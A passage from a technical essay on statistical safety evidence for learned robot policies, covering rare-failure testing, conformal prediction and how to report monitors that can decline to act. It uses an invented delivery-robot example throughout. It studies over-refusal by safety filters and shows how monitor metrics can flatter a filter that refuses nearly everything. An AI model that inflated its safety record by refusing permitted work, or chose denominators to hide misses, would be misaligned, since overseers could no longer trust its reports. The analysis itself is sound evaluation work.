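The factor ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that acts like the size of a bet. The procedure may adjust it using earlier rounds, but must set it before seeing the current one. For a 5% error rate, the test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. The 5% is the chance of reaching that verdict when the new policy is no better. It isn't the chance that a favourable verdict is wrong, although the paper's main theorem is worded that way.

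Snyder and colleagues applied this to recorded runs from an earlier study that compared two policies on ten tasks. Five tasks were simulated, with up to 200 runs per policy, and five were on real robots, with up to 50. A fixed test would use every run. The table gives the total number of runs that three approaches needed, counting the maximum number of runs for any task where the test was inconclusive.

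| Test | Simulated runs | Real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 2,000 | 500 |
| Best sequential test, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit for each subtask | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE reduced the number of runs by 70% in simulation and 43% on real robots. Most of this reduction comes from stopping early and giving partial credit, since an older sequential test with the same partial-credit scores needed 604 and 260 runs, respectively. One simulated task and one real task never produced a verdict.

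I would not expect savings like these when the question is whether a violation rate is very low.

Comparing two policies with different success rates gives useful information in many rounds, whereas almost every episode of a safe policy ends without a violation. Partial credit doesn't help much either, because a policy can make better progress on its task without becoming safer. Snyder and colleagues also stress that the method relies on independent runs under unchanging conditions, so early stopping doesn't solve the clustering problem.

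### Harms too rare to count

For some harms, even one violation in 3,000 episodes is far too many. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure.

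Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe one failure if the failure probability were one in a billion per ten-hour flight. On average, it would take over a million years with one test system and 114 years with 10,000.

They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment, they estimated that one program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

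The second is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, each fails once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, the vote should fail only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that a long test can easily miss this problem. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, yet assuming independence could make the system look hundreds of times safer than it is.

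The same mistake is possible with a learned policy and its monitor. The delivery robot's policy is unsafe in 5% of deliveries and its monitor misses 12% of those, so 0.6% of all deliveries are unsafe and missed by the monitor. Multiplying the two rates is correct here because the developers measured the miss rate on the policy's own unsafe deliveries. A miss rate measured on other hazards could be much lower, especially if the policy and the monitor learned from the same data and fail in the same situations.

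Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. Such an observer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to conclude that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable.

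Developers can reply that they often do have prior evidence, such as the record of earlier versions. Suppose the delivery robot's developers have a prior belief worth 2,700 clean deliveries, and they then observe 300 real ones. Their bound is about 0.1%, as if they had observed 3,000, but nine-tenths of the support comes from the prior. Relying on the prior this heavily is reasonable only if the new version is at least as safe as the earlier evidence suggests. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure whether two pieces of software are similar enough to support that assumption. Differences between seeds make it even harder to justify for learned policies.

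A development method's good record adds little evidence about its next system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system five times out of five, and the observer started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), with n = 5, gives a probability of only 6/7 that the sixth system will be reliable enough.

Another use of prior evidence depends on the system's design. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's structure can give a simple formula for an assessor's confidence in it. Suppose a complex controller has a separate emergency stop, simple enough that it may have no design faults. If the controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and an assessor puts the chance of any design fault in the stop at 1%, multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000. This calculation requires a good justification for the 1%, and the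 assessor's doubts about the two parts must be independent. A large learned network is unlikely to be simple enough to serve as the stop.

*Rare-event simulation* makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for this. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in 1 delivery in 10,000, and the robot hits the pedestrian in 2% of those cases. That is 2 collisions per million deliveries, and ordinary testing would take 1.5 million collision-free deliveries to bound the rate at that level. If the developers instead simulate 3,000 deliveries that all include the van and the pedestrian, they should see about 60 collisions, enough to estimate the 2% fairly well. They then multiply that estimate by 1/10,000 to get the collision rate per delivery.

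*Importance sampling* generalises this. The tester draws risky scenes more often than they occur in normal operation and gives each episode a weight W, equal to the scene's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the number of episodes. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) used a learned model of which situations are critical to choose them, and ran about 120,000 simulated episodes for each configuration of a four-legged robot. On a real robot it used 50 episodes, whose effective sample size was

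(ΣW)² / ΣW² = 12.4

Very unequal weights cause this loss, because a few episodes dominate the total. The precision of the failure rate itself depends mainly on the weights of the episodes that failed. The intervals for the real robot came from resampling the 50 episodes. This method has the same weakness as the normal approximation, because it would have given an interval of zero width if no episode had failed.

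Rare-event simulation assumes that the tester knows how often the dangerous scenes occur and the simulator reproduces what the robot would do in them. If the tester assumes that the van appears in 1 delivery in 10,000 but it actually appears in 1 in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also excludes any danger the test could not generate.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in 2011 and accepted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment, including whatever decides if each result was correct. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

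Designers can sometimes avoid needing such extreme figures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms. The delivery robot's developers could similarly limit its weight and speed so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone seriously. They could then accept a higher collision rate, which a few thousand deliveries would be enough to test.

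## What does a stated miscoverage level promise?

Developers also offer bounds on errors as evidence of safety. Suppose the delivery robot has a network that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it brakes as if every obstacle were 40 centimetres closer than the estimate. The developers say that this 40-centimetre bound has a *miscoverage* of 5%, meaning that the true error exceeds it 5% of the time. This figure describes errors in the distance estimates, though it is easy to mistake for a violation rate. The claim about distance estimates can itself mean several things.

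### Ninety-nine errors and one more

Bounds like this often come from *conformal prediction*, which uses the ranking of held-out errors. In the *split* version, the developers finish training the network before they collect those errors. They then run, say, 99 new simulated deliveries as a calibration set, record the network's largest error in each, and sort them. The bound is the 95th smallest error, which is 40 centimetres in this invented example.

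To see why this works, put the error from the next delivery together with the 99 calibration errors. If the 100 deliveries are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (assuming no ties). It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if its rank is 96 or higher, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. For n calibration errors and a miscoverage level α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

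k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

This argument holds for any network and any distribution of its errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model, although its bound will be wide. According to Lindemann and colleagues, when the errors have a continuous distribution, the average miscoverage is at most 1/(n + 1) below the stated level, so the bound isn't needlessly cautious.

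With n errors, the lowest miscoverage level that gives a finite bound is 1/(n + 1). With 99 errors, this is 1%, and the bound is the largest error. Any lower level would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the bound is infinite. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) give the equivalent rule in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* that n must be at least (1 − α)/α, where α is the miscoverage level. A 5% level therefore requires at least 19 errors, and a 0.1% level requires at least 999.

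### The calibration set in hand

The ranking argument treats the calibration errors and the new error as a single random draw, so the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. In practice, they collect one set, compute one bound and install it in every robot. If those 99 deliveries happened to be easy, the bound is too small, and every later delivery relies on it.

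Once the bound is fixed at 40 centimetres, its true miscoverage is also fixed, but unknown. If the deliveries are independent, the true miscoverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. It is between 2.0% and 9.0% for nine calibration sets in ten, and exceeds 5% for about 44%.

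Readers can check the 44% with the binomial formula. The true miscoverage exceeds 5% exactly when the bound falls below the worst 5% of all possible errors. This happens when at most 4 of the 99 calibration errors come from that worst 5%, which has a probability of about 44%.

*False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction* (Blain, Thirion and Neuvial, 2025) similarly found that the share of cases outside the bounds could fluctuate strongly around its average when a dataset was split repeatedly. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that split conformal methods nearly achieve the desired level with high probability for the data in hand. With only 99 errors, though, the actual miscoverage can be 9% when the desired level is 5%.

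A stronger promise includes both a miscoverage level and a confidence. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction can provide it. For the robot, the developers might promise that, for at least 95% of calibration sets, the procedure produces a bound whose true miscoverage is at most 5%. They can achieve this by choosing a larger error from the same sorted list.

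| Bound, from 99 errors | Average miscoverage | Calibration sets for which true miscoverage exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 5% | 44% |
| 96th smallest | 4% | 26% |
| 97th smallest | 3% | 12% |
| 98th smallest | 2% | 3.9% |
| Largest | 1% | 0.6% |

The rule in *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) is to choose the row with the smallest bound that meets both the level and the confidence. Here, that bound is the 98th smallest error. If that error is 70 centimetres, the robot has to brake as if obstacles were 70 centimetres closer than estimated, so it stops more often and delivers more slowly.

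More calibration data reduces this cost. With 1,000 errors, the same promise needs the 962nd smallest, which has an average miscoverage of 3.9%. The minimum is 59 errors, compared with 19 for the average promise. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which runs the ordinary procedure at the stricter level

α − √(ln(1/β) / 2n)

where β is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. With α and β both at 5%, this needs at least 639 errors before it gives any finite bound, about eleven times as many as the exact rule. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this formula, and chooses the stronger promise because a single calibration set stays fixed while the vehicle operates.

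Developers can also keep the ordinary rule and collect enough data to make bad calibration sets unlikely. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the beta distribution to calculate how much data is needed. By this method, calibrating on about 1,400 errors would keep the true miscoverage of a 5% bound below 6% for 95% of calibration sets.

The stronger promise needs independent cases, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, while the average promise needs only exchangeable ones. Suppose a fixed set of 100 different errors is shuffled, with the first 99 used for calibration and the last assigned to the next delivery. The errors are exchangeable, so the average miscoverage is 5%. But the first 99 errors determine the last one, so the miscoverage given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%, and no choice of confidence level can fix this.

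Keeping training and calibration data separate also matters. *Full* conformal prediction uses the same data for both. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial example in which the average promise holds at a 5% miscoverage level, but for almost 5% of datasets, the prediction sets miss every future case.

### One step or the whole delivery

The 40-centimetre bound covers a whole delivery because the developers ranked the largest error from each one. They could instead calculate a separate bound for each time step, using the errors at that step in all the calibration deliveries. If a delivery has 500 steps and each step's bound has a miscoverage of 5%, the error would exceed the bound at an average of 25 steps per delivery.

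A *union bound* can turn per-step guarantees into a guarantee for the whole delivery. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. To get a 5% miscoverage level for the whole delivery, the developers therefore divide 5% by the 500 steps and use 0.01% for each step, which requires at least 9,999 calibration deliveries. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that over long time spans, this division makes bounds too conservative to be practical.

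Hsu and Tsukamoto avoid the division by ranking runs by their largest error, as the robot's developers did. The number of runs needed then doesn't depend on the number of steps, so 19 runs are still enough for a 5% level. But one difficult moment sets the margin for the whole run. If the distance network is inaccurate only during fast turns, the robot must still keep the wide margin when driving slowly in a straight line.

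Some methods reduce this waste by giving each time step its own weight before taking the largest error. Geng and colleagues instead divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each, since errors often depend more on the situation than on the time. For example, camera images may blur at high speed, no matter when the vehicle reaches that speed. In tests on a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the calculated range of places the car could reach was significantly smaller than with time-based weights.

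A whole-delivery guarantee still applies only to deliveries like those in the calibration set. If those lasted up to 500 steps, the 5% doesn't apply to a delivery of 1,000 steps, which gives the network more opportunities for a large error. The guarantee also applies to each delivery separately, so a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day with a true miscoverage of 5% will exceed its error bound on about one delivery a day on average.

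### Why miscoverage is not a violation rate

Suppose the developers also recorded the distance errors in the 1,000 simulated deliveries they used to measure the policy's collision rate. As before, the policy collided in 50 of them. The other counts are invented for this example.

| Largest distance error | Collision | No collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 cm | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Within 40 cm | 41 | 911 | 952 |

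The observed miscoverage (4.8%) and the collision rate (5.0%) are similar, but they measure different things. Only 9 deliveries had both a collision and an error above the bound. In the other 39 deliveries with errors above the bound, the robot didn't collide, perhaps because it misjudged the distance to a wall it was moving away from. In 41 deliveries, the robot collided even though its estimates stayed within the bound. A pedestrian may have stepped out too late for it to stop, or wet paving may have lengthened its braking distance.

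An error bound supports a safety claim only through a further argument, which says that no collision can happen if the bound holds and certain other assumptions are true. This gives

P(collision) ≤ P(error exceeds the bound) + P(another assumption fails)

The miscoverage level limits only the first term. In the example, the 41 collisions within the bound show that another assumption failed in at least 4.1% of the deliveries.

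Geng and colleagues use bounds on perception error to calculate every state a vehicle could reach, then check that none is unsafe. The calculation assumes that the developers know how the vehicle responds to each command. If the tyres slip more than the developers' model allows, the vehicle can leave the calculated region even when every perception error is within its bound.

Hsu and Tsukamoto learn a model of the motion from data instead of requiring a known one, and use conformal prediction to bound the learned model's error. Their safety result requires that every state have an allowed control action that would keep the system safe despite an error of that size. A robot with weak brakes might have no such action, however accurate the error bound is. Their basic method also assumes noise-free calibration data.

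### When the outcome is yes or no

The developers could try to avoid these extra assumptions by applying conformal prediction directly to collisions. They would score each delivery 1 if it ended in a collision and 0 if it didn't, and then rank the scores. Coppola and Mazo argue that this does not give a valid safety certificate, because conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes and does not estimate how often each one happens.

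With 99 calibration deliveries and a 5% miscoverage level, the predicted set depends on the 95th smallest score. If at most 4 deliveries ended in a collision, that score is 0 and the set is "no collision". If 5 or more did, the score is 1 and the set is "collision or no collision", which can't be wrong but is useless.

Suppose the true collision rate is 6%. Then 28% of calibration sets lead to the prediction "no collision", which is wrong for 6% of later deliveries. The other 72% lead to the useless prediction, which is never wrong. The average miscoverage is only 1.7%, so the promise holds. But developers who got the prediction "no collision" would be wrong to conclude that the collision rate is at most 5%. Coppola and Mazo show the same problem for the two-parameter promise with a calibration set of just two cases. When the true rate is above the target, the method reaches its stated confidence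 only by making useless predictions often enough.

In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) train a network to estimate the starting states from which a system can stay safe. They then sample N states that the network classifies as safe, simulate the system from each one, and count the failures, k. In one test with three simulated cars, tolerating some failures raised the share of states they could include from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed safety rate from 99.999% to 99.974%.

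Lin and Bansal derive the guarantee by setting the conformal level to (k + 1)/(N + 1). Coppola and Mazo object that the theorem requires a level chosen before anyone sees the calibration results, whereas this one depends on k, the number of failures. Lin and Bansal also say that the safe fraction follows a beta distribution whose parameters depend on k. But for a given controller and set of states, the safe fraction is a fixed number, and only its estimate varies from sample to sample.

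The objection to the derivation is correct, but Lin and Bansal's final formula is the same as the exact binomial bound. For the three cars, they found 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations and reported, at 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the states were safe. The binomial bound justifies this figure as long as the confidence level was fixed in advance.

Coppola and Mazo also criticise a 2024 paper by Chilakamarri and colleagues that builds on this framework. They make the same kind of criticism of *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), but there it is too broad. Vincent and colleagues prove their bound on the failure probability directly from the binomial distribution. The dispute is over a remark after the proof, which says that conformal prediction reduces to the same bound when outcomes are yes or no.

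A limited version of that remark is defensible. Suppose the developers decide in advance to use the 98th smallest of 99 scores, and to accept the policy only if the predicted set is "no collision". They will then accept it only if at most one delivery ends in a collision, and a policy with a true collision rate above 5% has at most a 3.9% chance of passing. This is a valid binomial test described in conformal terms. The conformal description adds nothing and could lead readers to misread the result, so I agree with Coppola and Mazo's advice to use binomial intervals. They leave open whether some other form of conformal prediction could estimate a failure rate.

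The critique came out in February 2025, and none of the criticised authors appears to have published a reply. That November, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) used the same disputed derivation, setting its conformal level from the observed number of failures.

Conformal prediction is still the right tool when the developers need a margin in centimetres, newtons or another unit, because it calculates the margin from the data. A binomial bound can show how often a 40-centimetre margin fails, but only after someone has proposed that margin. Lindemann and colleagues describe related uses, including controllers that account for prediction errors and monitors that predict failures while a machine is running.

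### Reporting the bound

Once the 40-centimetre bound is fixed, each new delivery either stays within it or doesn't, so the developers can estimate its miscoverage from a separate test set with an exact binomial interval. The error exceeded the bound in 48 of the 1,000 simulated deliveries, an observed rate of 4.8% with a 95% upper confidence bound of 6.1%. This result applies to the bound the developers will install, whereas the nominal 5% is an average over bounds they might have calculated.

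The developers could report it like this: *The distance error stays within 40 centimetres throughout a delivery of up to 500 steps, with a nominal miscoverage of 5% on average over calibration sets. The bound comes from 99 calibration deliveries. In 1,000 separate test deliveries, the error exceeded it 48 times (4.8%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.1%).*

If the developers had used the two-parameter promise, they would also need to state its confidence. The number of calibration deliveries shows how much the true miscoverage could differ from 5% by chance, and stating the time span keeps readers from mistaking a per-step level for a promise about the whole delivery. The developers should report the collision rate separately, with its own count and interval.

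## What must be reported when the system can decline to act?

The 40-centimetre margin applies to every delivery the robot makes, but the monitor can also reject a delivery altogether. Rejecting more deliveries can improve the safety record, which makes the record hard to interpret. Few collisions among the cleared deliveries could mean that the monitor identifies the dangerous ones or that it clears almost none.

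### Four counts, five rates

The developers reran the declined deliveries in the simulator, so they know how the policy would have done in all 1,000.

| | Policy collides | Policy does not collide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor clears | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Monitor declines | 44 | 356 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The rates that describe the monitor are all ratios of these counts.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Value |
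|---|---|---|---|
| Claim coverage | Cleared deliveries (600) | All deliveries (1,000) | 60% |
| False-claim rate | Cleared deliveries with a collision (6) | Cleared deliveries (600) | 1.0% |
| Joint rate | Cleared deliveries with a collision (6) | All deliveries (1,000) | 0.6% |
| Miss rate | Cleared deliveries with a collision (6) | Deliveries unsafe for the policy (50) | 12% |
| Safe cases refused | Declined deliveries that were safe for the policy (356) | Deliveries safe for the policy (950) | 37% |

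Three of the rates have the same numerator, so the choice of denominator alone can change the figure from 0.6% to 12%. A bad monitor can also score well on any one of the rates. The next table compares the robot's monitor with three bad ones, again using invented figures.

| Monitor | Claim coverage | False-claim rate | Joint rate | Miss rate | Safe cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's monitor | 60% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 12% | 37% |
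| Clears 10% of deliveries at random | 10% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 10% | 90% |
| Clears only the 10 easiest | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Clears everything, on an easier campus | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |

The random monitor has a better joint rate and miss rate than the real one, although it uses no information about the deliveries. Its false-claim rate is 5%, the same as the policy would have with no monitor. The monitor that clears everything matches the real one's false-claim rate only because the policy collides in 1% of deliveries on the easier campus. The monitor that clears ten deliveries has three perfect scores, but the robot almost never leaves the depot. Ten deliveries without a collision also support an upper bound no lower than 26% on its false-claim rate.

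The robot's logs from real pavements give only the first three rates, because the other two depend on what would have happened if the robot had made the deliveries it declined.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) is a good example of fuller reporting. It describes a system that can reword a robot policy's instructions but declines when rewording seems likely to do harm. In simulation, calibrating the threshold for declining reduced the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that got through, from 38.9% to 9.3%. The paper also reports how often the system declined in helpful cases, how often it declined overall, and how often the robot succeeded.

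### From the joint rate to the false-claim rate

The false-claim rate is a conditional probability, so it equals the joint rate divided by claim coverage:

P(violation | claim) = P(claim and violation) / P(claim)

For the delivery robot, this is 0.6% / 60% = 1%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the same formula for any classifier that can decline to answer.

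The division matters most when claim coverage is low. Suppose a developer guarantees a joint rate of at most 5%, and the monitor clears 20% of deliveries. Out of 1,000 deliveries, 200 are cleared, and the guarantee allows 50 violations among them, so a quarter of the safety claims could be false. If claim coverage were 5%, all the safety claims could be false. A 5% joint guarantee would not be an achievement for the delivery robot, because its policy collides in only 5.0% of simulated deliveries without a monitor.

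Both rates have legitimate uses. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends bounding the joint rate when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and the rate among accepted cases when only low-risk cases should go ahead. A city that wants to limit collisions per 1,000 orders could use the joint rate, but someone deciding whether to trust a clearance needs the false-claim rate.

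Their version of the second rate is an average over batches of cases, and a batch with no accepted cases counts as zero. It is close to the false-claim rate for large batches but equals the joint rate for batches of one, so a developer who uses this measure should state the batch size.

A guarantee on the miss rate, the share of failures that get no warning, also needs to be converted into a failure rate among runs without a warning. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a warning system for a simulated drone from 25 recorded failures and a set of safe flights. The drone crashed in 52% of demonstrations and the guaranteed miss rate was set at 20%, so up to 10.4% of all flights could crash without a warning (0.52 × 0.20). Even if none of the 48% of flights that were safe set off a false alarm, up to 18%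 of the flights without a warning could crash (10.4 of every 58.4). The drone did much better in the test, with no collisions in 50 flights.

Developers often calibrate a joint rate because it is mathematically easier. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from miscoverage to other kinds of average loss. The method requires that making the threshold stricter never increases the loss in any case. A joint violation meets this condition because refusing more cases can only remove violations. The false-claim rate doesn't meet it, because the rate can rise as the monitor gets stricter. For example, a loose monitor might clear 100 deliveries with two collisions, a false-claim rate of 2%, while a stricter one might clear 10 with one collision, a rate of 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, their method can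 miss its target by almost any amount.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to the error rate among accepted cases. It adds a correction, β, for how much the result changes when one calibration case is removed. On an image-classification task with 1,000 calibration images, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. But the derivation establishes only that

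joint rate ≤ α × claim coverage + β

where α is the target. Dividing by claim coverage gives a bound of α + β / claim coverage on the error rate among accepted cases. The published corollary leaves out this last division and gives α + β. At 20% claim coverage, a correction of 0.6 points should be 3 points.

A simpler approach is to fix the threshold first and then count violations among the claims in fresh data. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* does this with the exact binomial bound and requires no assumption about how errors change with the threshold. In a test on heart recordings, its system answered for 71.2% of patients and disagreed with the cardiologist on 7.4% of those. For the delivery robot, 6 collisions in 600 cleared deliveries give the 2.0% upper bound calculated earlier, which applies directly to the false-claim rate without any division.

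### A robot arm that can refuse

Singh and colleagues tested a robot arm that can abstain on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. The system generates eight candidate actions by adding random noise to copies of the policy's proposed action. A network then estimates the risk of the chosen action from the camera images, the arm's position, the action and the identity of the task. The researchers calibrated the network's threshold for a 5% target.

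The paper describes a smaller run, labelled "50 cells", and a larger one of 1,250 decisions, labelled "250 cells". Its headline table mixes results from the two. The figures below are from the larger run unless stated otherwise.

As described earlier, abstention reduced violations from 8.6% of decisions to 3.1% of executed decisions, at 80% claim coverage. The joint rate, meaning the share of all decisions that were both executed and in violation, was therefore about 2.5%. These figures also imply that the network let through about 29% of the violating decisions (2.5 / 8.6) and refused about 15% of the safe ones. Both estimates are rough because the published numbers are medians over many splits of the data.

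Most of the improvement came from the network rather than the conformal calibration. An ordinary threshold, chosen on held-out data without any guarantee, gave 3.4% violations at 79% claim coverage. Its results varied more, though, with a violation rate above 14.3% in the worst 5% of splits, compared with 6.1% for the calibrated threshold.

The paper reports that "net task success" rose from 68% to 71%. Declining to act can't turn a failure into a success unless the fallback completes the task, and Singh and colleagues tested no fallback. The 71% therefore seems to leave out the refused decisions. If so, the robot acted and succeeded in only 57% of all decisions (0.80 × 0.71), down from 68%. But this reading doesn't fit the paper's figures for a hypothetical perfect monitor, which are 83% success at 91% claim coverage. That would mean success in 76% of all decisions, more than the 68% the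 policy achieves when it never abstains, so the success figures are not reliable.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Decisions refused | Violations among executed decisions | Splits within 5%, one threshold for all tasks | Splits within 5%, a threshold per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketchup | 46% | 12.4% | 71% | 93% |
| Tomato sauce | 59% | 10.3% | 78% | 94% |
| Milk | 48% | 8.7% | 79% | 95% |
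| Alphabet soup | 15% | 4.5% | 91% | 94% |
| Salad dressing | 18% | 2.9% | 93% | 96% |
| Other five tasks | 10% | 1.8% | 96% | 97% |

The robot declined to act on about half of the decisions in the three hardest tasks, and the decisions it carried out in those tasks still had the most violations. Giving each task its own threshold helped, but overall claim coverage fell from 80% to 74%. The individual violation rates are uncertain because another table in the paper gives 6.1% for ketchup and less than 5% for tomato sauce and milk. Ketchup is above the target in both tables.

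Singh and colleagues state a theorem that at most 5% of executed decisions will end in a violation. Their calibration rule doesn't establish this. For a calibration set of n decisions and a target ε, it requires

(number of decisions executed with a violation) / n ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1)

With 375 calibration decisions and a 5% target, the rule allows 17 executed violations. Because the denominator includes refused decisions, the rule limits the joint rate, which is the share of all decisions that are both executed and violations. A 5% joint rate allows violations in 6.25% of executed decisions at 80% claim coverage, and would allow 12% at the 41% claim coverage for tomato sauce. The proof relies on conformal risk control. The justification, given in an appendix, is that the executed-violation rate changes in only one direction as the threshold moves. That is true of the joint rate but not of the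 rate in the theorem.

The rule also has a misprint. It selects the smallest threshold that meets the condition instead of the largest, which would make the robot refuse everything if followed literally. Even when corrected, the rule doesn't match the results. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method falls at most 2/(n + 1) below its target when the scores vary continuously, so the average joint rate should be at least 4.5%, but the reported figures imply about 2.5%. The experiments probably used a stricter rule than the printed one, so their good results are weak evidence for the theorem.

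The abstract also says that the bound "holds on 86% of bootstrap splits", a result from the smaller run. The researchers randomly divided the same decisions into training, calibration and test sets 500 times. Each time, they retrained the network, reset the threshold, and counted the bound as holding if the violation rate among executed test decisions was at most 5%.

The 86% is the share of splits on which the bound held, not the share of actions that were safe or the confidence in the 5% limit. The splits reuse the same decisions, so 500 of them provide much less evidence than 500 new experiments. The test sets were also small. If each had about 75 decisions, like the calibration sets, the robot would have executed about 58 of them, and three violations would have exceeded the limit. A system with a true violation rate of 2.7%, the median in this run, would then stay within the limit only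 79% of the time. In the larger run, the bound held on 94% of splits. A count of violations among executed decisions in one untouched test set would be easier to interpret than either percentage.

### A guarantee that any classifier can meet

A system can have a guaranteed miss rate even if its classifier is very poor, because it can compensate by refusing more actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured these extra refusals in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A *world model* is a network that predicts what a robot will observe after an action. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a *latent*. A *latent safety filter* is a monitor that uses the latent to accept or refuse each action.

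Calibration here uses only unsafe actions, which the paper calls hazards. The researchers scored 598 held-out hazards for risk and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. By the ranking argument behind the 40-centimetre margin, a new hazard exchangeable with these has at most an 11/599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below the threshold, which meets the 2% target.

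This argument holds even if the scores are uninformative. A classifier that gave every action a random score would also accept about 2% of hazards. It would accept only about 2% of safe actions too, so the robot would hardly move.

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block in a random position that was visible only in the camera images. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. The researchers compared three designs with the same planner and target miss rate. In the first, a classifier used the latent of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model was also trained on safety labels. The third added a separate network, trained only on safety labels, to produce a latent for the filter.

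Mootz and colleagues compared the latents themselves by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions there. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

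| | No filter | Ordinary world model | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | – | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | – | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped before the goal | 0% | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Episodes ending in contact | 48% | 4% | 1% | 7% |

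All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, but the one with a separate safety network refused about half as many safe actions as the other two and reached about twice as many goals. A customer who saw only the percentage of hazards accepted would think the three were equivalent.

The filter that was best at reaching goals also had the most contacts, mainly with walls. The bound applies to each hazardous action, not to whole episodes, and a ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something. The overall miss rate can also be low when the rate for one kind of hazard is high. The filter on the ordinary world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, which the model's latent didn't represent.

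Overlap is useful for comparing latents, but it doesn't predict how many safe actions a real filter will refuse. The filters in the experiment could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of hazards, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. Overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells reduced it from about 96% to about 85% for the ordinary world model. Overlap didn't rank the designs exactly either, since the second had slightly lower overlap than the first but refused slightly more safe actions. All of these results come from one simulated maze.

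### What happens to declined cases

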